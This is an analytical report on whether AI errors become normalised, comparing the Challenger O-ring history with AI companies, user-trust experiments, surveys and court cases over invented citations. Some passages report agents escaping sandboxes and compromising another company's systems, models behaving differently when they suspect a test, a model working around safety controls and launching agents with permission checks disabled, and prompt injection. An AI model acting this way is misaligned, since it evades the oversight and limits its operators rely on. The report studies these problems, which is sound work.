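### Which conditions hold for AI models

Vendors can replace models that run on their own servers much faster than cars or payment cards can be replaced, because they can switch every customer at once. The contracts and routines around a model last longer, as do models that people download and run themselves.

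The condition about gatekeepers is only partly met for AI. A few companies could make a change that reached most users, but those companies also make the faulty product. By contrast, Visa imposed its rule on banks and shops, and Chrome applied its label to other people's websites. A comparable gatekeeper for AI would have to be an organisation that vendors can't do without and that doesn't profit from the present arrangement, such as a large public buyer or an insurer. Some of the cloud platforms and app stores that might otherwise fill this role belong to companies that sell AI models themselves.

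Losses from AI errors fall mostly on users and third parties rather than vendors, which makes a reversal less likely. Courts and legislators could shift some of those losses, as the card networks did. Until they do, telling users in small print to verify everything is rather like blaming crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". Careful users would catch more errors, just as careful drivers have fewer crashes, but the warning gives vendors little reason to build a second line of defence like the one Nader wanted in cars.

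Chrome put its warning only on pages that failed a test, so a site owner could remove it by fixing the page. The small print, by contrast, appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it gives the vendor no incentive to improve and doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

Only some errors have an easy fix. Software can look up a reference in a library catalogue before the user sees it, so a large buyer could require that references exist and easily test whether they do. No similar check exists for a misreading of data like the one in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. A rule against invented references might even repeat the experience with chip cards. Vendors would put their effort into the fault that buyers measure, and offices that had stopped finding false references might also stop checking whether real references support the claims attached to them.

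AI vendors face more competition over accuracy than Microsoft faced over gene names, because a customer who catches a model inventing things can often try a rival quickly. That competition doesn't push vendors to fix errors that customers miss and that harm other people.

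## Accident investigations and the acceptance of known faults

NASA engineers knew about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger for more than eight years before it killed anyone. Their decisions in those years are the standard example of people growing used to a known fault, and several writers now compare AI companies with NASA.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a back-up. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joint bent open under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design and warned in writing of "catastrophic failure".

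The first in-flight damage occurred in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. The crew returned safely, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had bent, and moved the joint into a more serious category, for parts with no back-up whose failure could kill the crew. NASA required a back-up, so managers waived this requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

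O-ring damage became common from early 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Because of that 0.005-inch margin, Marshall's problem report concluded that the damage need not hold up future launches.

The leak test caused part of the increase in O-ring damage. Technicians tested the joints with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that kept hot gas off the rings. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because it made the test more reliable.

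In January 1985, soot got past two primary O-rings in the joints between booster segments during the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol judged this "not desirable" but "acceptable". That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly double the supposed maximum, and never sealed, though the back-up held. Marshall imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal hold that had to be resolved or waived before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived it for the next six flights and then for Challenger's final flight.

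On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes the conference call that followed. A senior Marshall engineer said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, was asked to quantify the danger and couldn't. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its recommendation.

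Until that evening, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready, but Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The Presidential Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

### Acceptance without rule-breaking

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the Challenger case. In *System Effects*, she describes three kinds of warning that are easy to discount. Some were *mixed*, because a clean flight followed a damaged one and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were *weak*, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The cold launch of January 1985 fits this description, since Thiokol blamed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually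 the warnings became *routine*, and damage on nearly every flight looked like a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

Each acceptance also set a precedent. Reviewers came to compare new damage with what they had accepted last time, rather than with the expectation that gas would never touch the rings. This is path dependence in a fairly strict sense, because the order of events changed the decision. If the 0.171-inch burn had come on the first flight, NASA might well have grounded the shuttle.

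Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knew the risk and gambled. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes. The engineers had analysed the damage and believed the shuttle was safe, and NASA staff believed that following every procedure had made it safe. A waiver is a procedure, so an inspector who looked only for missing signatures would have found little wrong. However, the commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and managers at that level did not know about this one.

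Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem without anyone having to lie. In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis of the cold-weather damage. The top-level review later that month received a single reference to the damage, which called it acceptable partly because of "redundancy", the back-up that NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982.

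NASA reformed itself after the Challenger accident, but the reforms did not last. Budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and those crews had returned safely.

### Applying the accidents to AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) consider Challenger alongside two other disasters and look for the same four mechanisms in companies that build AI.

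Barkett and colleagues call the first mechanism *production pressure*. Their clearest example is Boeing's 737 MAX, which the company developed from an existing aircraft to compete with Airbus. Certifying it as a variant of the old 737 spared airlines costly simulator training. Medical devices cleared for their likeness to older ones have a similar advantage. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. In AI, Barkett and colleagues point to competition between a few companies and between the United States and China, and argue that people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. This is their most serious charge, but they support it poorly. Three of the four works they cite for it date from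 2018 or earlier, before anyone was selling chatbots like today's, and none is a record of a company deciding whether to release a model.

*False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even if the true risk had been one in 25 per flight, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights (0.96^24). Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases in the same way. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. The incident undermines confidence in containment, but it doesn't show that anyone had come to accept such escapes, and OpenAI published a report on it.

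Barkett and colleagues' historical example of structural secrecy is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds that they didn't report. When a relief valve stuck open, contradictory instrument readings left them unable to tell what was happening in the reactor. The more common explanation blames the complexity of the plant, and Barkett and colleagues offer theirs as an addition to it. Their evidence from AI companies comes mainly from safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first, and people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of staff. Several of these researchers describe a process close to Vaughan's, in which standards slipped after releases where nothing visibly went wrong.

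The evidence is strongest for *weakened oversight*. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outside groups also test models, but often on the company's terms. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, and discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This arrangement is more open than Boeing's was, but it falls well short of what Barkett and colleagues recommend, which is evaluators who need neither the developer's cooperation nor its money.

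### Growing trust in agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI agents act on their own output. His 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on the blog Embrace The Red, starts from the principle that a language model is an untrusted part of any system, so something else should check its output before it has consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong without the check, and organisations begin to skip it "because 'it worked last time'". Meanwhile, agents have wiped a production database and formatted hard drives. Rehberger also notes that vendors promote agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers.

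The software developer Simon Willison (2025) shares the concern in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm. He means attacks by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. A clean record is particularly poor evidence that a system can withstand deliberate attacks. Millions of ordinary uses show a lot about ordinary errors, but attackers look for cases that ordinary use never reached.

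Rehberger gives examples of agents doing damage but does not measure how often organisations checked them before and after they became popular. The essay therefore makes the drift plausible but does not show how far it has gone. The planning office could be drifting too, with less information than NASA had. NASA recovered most of its boosters and measured the burns, whereas the office never learns about a false reference if both its junior and its client miss it.

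### What a study of disasters leaves out

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happens after a disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in all five industries it covered. That review was about applications of Vaughan's concept, so it can't show how often drift ends in failure either.

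Without that rate, it is hard to tell how much finding the four mechanisms at an AI company should raise our estimate of its risk. Suppose one company in 100 is heading for a disaster, and every such company has all four. If 90 percent of the safe companies also have them, finding them raises the estimated risk from 1 percent to only 1.1 percent. If 10 percent do, the estimate rises to about 9 percent. Practically every company has deadlines and a management hierarchy, so finding those two mechanisms may raise the estimate only slightly. A regulator that relies on the company it regulates is less common, so finding one is probably more informative.

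Vaughan writes that NASA always halted flights for problems that clearly threatened to destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it gradually came to accept ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. By analogy, companies would probably fix an AI error that visibly wipes a customer's database sooner than one that slightly distorts a thousand reports. Vaughan also warns that people looking back can't see the accidents that the reforms after Challenger prevented.

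The other difficulty is that deviance requires a norm. NASA had a written requirement for a back-up, so anyone could see that going without one needed a waiver. No rule ever limited how many references a chatbot may invent. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes things worse, because without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be right, but a standard that starts low isn't evidence of drift. Rehberger's version of the argument avoids this problem, because distrusting unchecked input was an established practice long before language models.

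AI companies have started to write standards of their own, which set thresholds at which a model's abilities would require stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic still relies on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase matters. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, disputes one about AI that speeds up AI research, and asks Anthropic to state what score would have triggered the threshold for biological weapons. The request is sensible, but a numerical limit does not guarantee action, since the shuttle kept flying after the damage exceeded Thiokol's limit.

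### An unwanted behaviour that became rarer

At least one kind of bad AI behaviour has become less frequent, whereas it should persist or spread from one model to the next if AI companies were simply getting used to it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported fewer escapes from *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which developers test models (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). However, this result comes from controlled tests, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests.

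*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape the model's behaviour in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

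To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an older model never suspects it is being tested and escapes in 20 of every 100 tests. A newer model has the same tendencies, but it suspects a test in 40 of every 100 and behaves perfectly in those. It would escape in only 12 (20 percent of the remaining 60), although it would be no safer in real use. Without the estimate that cheema asks for, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the reported improvement comes from the model suspecting tests.

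Monitoring real work avoids some of this difficulty. In its internal use of the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. This rate is low, but it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

Barkett and colleagues propose tracking how companies revise their safety policies as a broader way to tell learning from normalisation. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are normalising risk. Researchers could already use Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Timing alone may not be enough, because AI companies now release models and report incidents so often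 that almost any revision will come soon after both a safety finding and a rival's launch. Researchers would also need the reasons that companies recorded when they made each change.

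## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to AI errors

In two experiments that varied when errors appeared, early errors mostly made people less forgiving. The experiments come close to testing whether AI users respond to errors as NASA's engineers responded to O-ring damage, accepting more of it as they saw more. If users did respond that way, those who saw errors early should have ended up more forgiving than those who saw them late.

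### When the errors come first

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked people to review a simulated image classifier that labelled 40 photographs of insects and similar creatures, 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, they rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 7. Of the 111 people included in the analysis, about half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little about insects.

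Among people who knew insects, trust depended a great deal on whether they saw the program's correct labels or its mistakes first. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it once the mistakes began. When the mistakes came first, people started with low trust and barely raised it, although the program finished with 19 correct labels in a row. Of these 27 people, only 8 reported even a slight increase in trust, 11 said they had never trusted the program, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One noticed that the program had become much better but had already dismissed it because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

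The novices trusted the program in either order and overestimated its accuracy, even though it was wrong more than half the time. This was probably because the novices couldn't tell which labels were wrong, as Nourani and colleagues suggest, rather than because they tolerated its errors.

That experiment took about 20 minutes, whereas *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched an imitation housing website twice, each time looking for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They earned 25 pence for each right answer. They could search by hand or press a button for a recommendation, and the recommendations in a session were either all right or all wrong. Participants were divided into eight groups, one for each possible order of good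 and bad sessions.

When the tool had only one good session, people trusted it more if that session came first than if it came last. With two good sessions, the order made no significant difference to average trust. When the tool started badly and then worked, people's trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an early fault if the tool seems to be learning.

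People's use of the advice may have recovered less completely than their trust. The table covers the last search of the study in the four groups that got good advice in the final session.

| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Opened the recommendation | Of those, submitted it as their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good, good | 69% | 89% |
| Good, bad, good | 58% | 93% |
| Bad, good, good | 69% | 72% |
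| Bad, bad, good | 63% | 73% |

Among people who opened the recommendation, about 91 percent used it if their first session had been good, compared with about 73 percent if it had been bad. Each group had only 32 or 33 people, so the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a single bad session still made people more careful four days later.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens after two years. The participants had no templates, clients or job descriptions built around the tool, and they faced long runs of errors instead of one false reference in 20. But the results count against the simplest version of the worry, that seeing errors is enough to make people tolerate them.

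The housing study also shows self-selection. In the group that got bad advice in all three sessions, the share who opened the recommendation fell from 54 percent in the first search to 29 percent in the last. A survey of only those still opening it would have missed many of the people who minded the errors.

### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found an even less forgiving reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts of business-school students' performance or a person's. Those who had seen neither perform mostly chose the model. Those who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

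This hurt their results, since the model was better. It was also a double standard, because they tolerated larger errors from a human, perhaps partly because they thought a person could learn from mistakes and the model couldn't. That belief would be odd to hold about a chatbot in 2026, when users have seen new versions improve on old ones, so they may now forgive AI errors more readily than Dietvorst's participants did. People in the housing study whose tool started badly and then improved seem to have been more forgiving in this way.

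In 2018 the same three researchers found an easy way to reduce the aversion. People chose an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could change each one only a little. This suggests that the imaginary planning office, which can edit its drafts, would accept an error-prone drafting tool on its first day, before it had any habits or sunk costs. That acceptance would not be lock-in, but it could supply the early adopters that lock-in requires.

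Later experiments often find that people believe AI too much rather than too little. This may be because chatbot users usually don't learn the right answer afterwards, as Dietvorst's participants did after each forecast.

### Missing an error and accepting one

A notice from the consultancy Analysis Group (2026) describes a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, who think that researchers often treat three different responses to a hallucination as one. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, *verification* is checking it against another source, and *reliance* is using it in a decision. An employee who uses a false reference has relied on it whether or not they spotted the error, but has accepted the error only if they spotted it.

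An intermediate case is an employee who knows that one reference in 20 is false and sends a report out unchecked, accepting a risk without seeing any particular error. To identify tolerance, an experiment therefore has to measure the error rate people think they face. The novices in the insect study overestimated the program's accuracy, so they did not knowingly accept its real error rate.

Confidence ratings can help to separate these cases. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports on five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in total. People answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With wrong advice from an AI, they gave a third as many right answers and felt more than twice as confident. People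 who had noticed the errors and accepted them would be unlikely to have become more confident, so the participants seem to have been deceived. However, few people could answer these questions from memory, whereas a planner reading about local roads has more information to judge by.

According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), being able to check a chatbot's answers doesn't solve the problem. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

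Some participants checked every answer, including the correct ones, because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never checked. Whether someone checked depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. If those attitudes come from years of using chatbots, early experience could plausibly shape later behaviour through them. But they could equally be the fixed differences between people that Heckman warned about.

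People who checked answers with a second AI tool tended to get more questions right, but people who searched the web did not. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier experiments on false news in which searching online raised people's chance of believing a false or misleading article by 18 to 22 percent. A workaround that relies on users looking things up may therefore let through more errors than its designers assume.

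For many participants, accepting the chatbot's answer without checking it was probably a sensible way to save effort. The experiment paid 10 pence for each question answered, so careful participants earned no more than hasty ones, and a wrong answer about the world's forests did them no harm.

### Manner and warnings

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This would show tolerance only if users noticed the errors and liked the eloquent system enough to make up for them. They may instead have missed the errors because the text read so well.

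To tell whether people accept AI errors or fail to notice them, an experiment has to ask about the text and the tool separately. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) has a suitable design because its 560 participants rated the accuracy of passages that were genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong, and also gave an overall evaluation. A participant who rated a passage as badly wrong but still thought well of the model would have noticed the error and accepted it.

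Yazan and colleagues also gave half their participants a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave each of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

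The effect may depend on the kind of friendliness the chatbot shows. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that politeness made them less susceptible to its false answers. The two findings can both be right, because politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different qualities, and a quiz is different from medical advice.

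A chatbot's friendly manner could contribute to lock-in by weakening the competition that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on. If it hides errors as well as these experiments suggest, a vendor may gain more from making its chatbot friendlier than from making it more accurate, and a curt but accurate rival might lose. A large buyer that runs its own tests would be less swayed by manner.

Liao and Sundar also tested three ways of prompting people to check, alongside a group that got no prompt. Some participants saw a small icon that warned of possible errors, some had to click a verification button before they could go on, and some could click it if they wanted to. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Where clicking was optional, those people may have been more suspicious to start with, so the button may not explain the whole drop.

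The icon is the closest equivalent in these experiments to the small-print warning under a chatbot's answers. If it is a fair stand-in, such warnings do little to make users more careful, though they may still help a vendor in court. Nearly half of the people offered the optional button used it, so more than half declined a check that took one click. They had never used this assistant before, so a routine built around it can't explain why they declined.

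### Why rare errors slip through

As models improve, people who check their work will find fewer errors, partly because there are fewer and partly because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the second effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. Searchers learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so they give that answer sooner.

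If a junior who checks references had the same miss rates, 16 of the 100 false references in a batch of 1,000 would get through. If an update to the tool cut the false references to 10, three would get through. The reports would still be better, but a tenfold drop in the tool's errors would reduce the errors in the office's reports only about fivefold.

Those exact rates probably don't carry over. Looking up a title in a catalogue is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, and a junior who looks up every title will miss few false ones. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that many misses in a task like Wolfe's came from hasty key presses, and that these misses mostly disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later used more complicated pictures and found that letting people correct themselves did not help much. The comparison fits best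 when a reader skims a long draft for anything that looks odd, which is how most people would have to search for a misread chart or a flawed experiment.

People look less hard for errors when there are fewer to find, which might be sensible. This is easy to mistake for growing tolerance, because complaints stop while errors keep getting into reports. But a new office with the same tool would miss just as many errors, so an office's history doesn't explain why it misses them.

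Airports deal with the problem by adding fake weapons to the images luggage screeners see. An office could add a few invented references to its drafts for the same reason, and the results would also help distinguish between the two explanations. If the junior misses the planted references, the office has trouble noticing errors, but if the junior finds them and the manager sends the report anyway, the office tolerates errors.

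### More use and less trust

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, and several organisations repeat theirs over time. None of the surveys here measures tolerance, because none includes a question about what error rate people would accept. Tolerance can't be inferred from trust alone, since a programmer who distrusts an AI tool might still happily use it with an error rate of one in five. Answers about use and trust can still help show which explanation of people's behaviour is more likely.

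Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey that has asked about AI tools since 2023.

| Survey year | Use AI tools or plan to | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 76% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 84% | 33% | 46% |

Between 2024 and 2025, AI tools improved a great deal, but programmers' trust in their accuracy fell by ten points. Different people answer the survey each year, so part of the fall may come from reluctant programmers who had started using the tools because their employers or colleagues did. Programmers may also have been giving the tools harder work. In the 2025 survey, 66 percent named answers that were "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, so these programmers were still noticing the errors.

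It can make sense to use a tool that one doesn't trust. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code, and an AI tool can produce it almost instantly. Checking it takes 10 minutes. If the code is right, the programmer saves 20 minutes, and if it is wrong, the programmer throws it away and has lost 10. The programmer saves 5 minutes on average if the tool is right half the time, and breaks even if it is right a third of the time.

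The result changes if some errors get past the check. Suppose one wrong answer in ten does, and each of these later takes three hours to repair. The programmer now loses an average of two and a half minutes each time they use the tool, so it makes more sense to write the code by hand. A programmer might therefore use the same tool all day for small scripts but never for a live payment system, while having the same low opinion of it in both cases.

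The 2025 survey fits this pattern of selective use. About three-quarters of respondents did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake can take down a working service, and 69 percent did not plan to use it for project planning. If tolerance were growing, people would gradually start using the tools for this kind of work while the error rate stayed the same. If people were becoming dependent, they would keep using the tools for work where they no longer save time, because they have forgotten how to do it themselves or their employer insists. The survey supports selective use more than either of these explanations, at least among programmers, who can run code to see whether it works.

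Office workers have no such quick test, and they seem to be less careful. Researchers led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 percent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 percent said it had led them to make mistakes in their work. Since those shares add up to 122 percent, at least 22 percent reported both.

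That group would be the best place to look for tolerance, because its members know from experience that unchecked output can go wrong. But the answers don't show the order of events, so the group would include both an employee who skipped the check, made an embarrassing mistake and has checked everything since, and one who still doesn't check. The figures also don't distinguish between a birthday message and a safety report.

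In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent as use spread, and the share who were worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent. The Pew Research Center's surveys of a representative panel of Americans also found that both use and concern rose. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT grew from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life grew from 37 percent in 2021 to half in 2025.

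This kind of concern covers jobs, privacy and much else besides errors, so it is a poor measure of what people think of a chatbot's accuracy. It does suggest that using AI hasn't made the public complacent. Pew's respondents would be unlikely to oppose a law setting reliability standards, although they might object if it made their favourite chatbot slower or more expensive.

A narrower set of questions from Pew comes closer to distinguishing between noticing errors and accepting them. In 2025, Pew asked the small minority of Americans who got news from chatbots about their experience, and roughly half said they at least sometimes came across news there that they thought was inaccurate. These people had noticed errors and still used the product. They may be tolerant of errors, or they may think a chatbot's news is worth hearing but should be confirmed before they repeat it.

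## Records of AI in use: legal filings, software teams and chatbot users

Surveys of AI users depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. Court decisions, code repositories and usage logs show more directly what people do about AI errors.

### Invented cases in court

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel of New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. News of the case spread widely, so American lawyers have since had ample warning that ChatGPT can invent cases.

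Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, and the list misses fakes that nobody spots. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 979 on 1 March 2026 (Haber, *The Invisible Ripple Effect*) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

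That growth doesn't show that AI tools were getting worse or lawyers more careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people file 1,000 AI-drafted documents in one year, 5 percent contain a fake case, and judges catch a fifth of those. The list gains 10 cases. Two years later people file 20,000, only 1 percent contain a fake case, and judges, who now know what to look for, catch half. The list gains 100 cases, although the error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

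AI use in legal work has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two California counties.

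The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there were never that many cases, all things considered.

Part of this fall may reflect delays in adding cases to the list. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so if they cover the whole list, 944 cases date from before 2026. But the list had only 979 cases in total on 1 March, two months into a quarter that eventually had 462. Charlotin must have added many decisions long after courts issued them, and there has been much less time for late additions to the third quarter than to the first.

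There is also some evidence that not every tool has improved. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't continue, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so free tools could have improved since then, but the results suggest that people using them may have waited longer for an improvement than lawyers with paid tools.

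Nobody knows how many fake citations courts miss. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) offers a rough comparison from science, because it searched for invented references directly instead of relying on complaints. The audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 invented references, of which journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction.

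### Penalties went up

Most American courts have become less tolerant of fake AI-generated citations, unlike NASA, where each damaged O-ring that did no harm made the next one easier to accept. In the federal cases against lawyers reviewed in *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Later penalties were much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order in Illinois for a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

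Some lawyers have lost the right to practise for a time. A federal appeals court suspended one for six months in June 2026, and the immigration appeals board then did the same (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*). In November, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended another indefinitely. That lawyer had cited four invented cases and been dishonest about them, but had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*). The AI errors therefore can't explain the whole penalty. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the severity of the consequences often depends on what a lawyer does after the error, such as owning up or blaming someone else.

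Not every court has become stricter. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations and wanted sanctions.

Rodriguez argues that penalties are too inconsistent to deter lawyers, and points to the growing number of cases. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, an opinion article, takes the same view. The rise in cases doesn't show that penalties fail to deter, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too. Finding out whether they work would require a count of AI-assisted filings, both with and without fabrications.

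### The duty to check

A federal appeals court in New Orleans also drafted a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts that the court dropped the idea because lawyers already had to file accurate papers. In *Fletcher*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed most of the quotations to real cases, which makes them harder to detect than citations to cases that don't exist.

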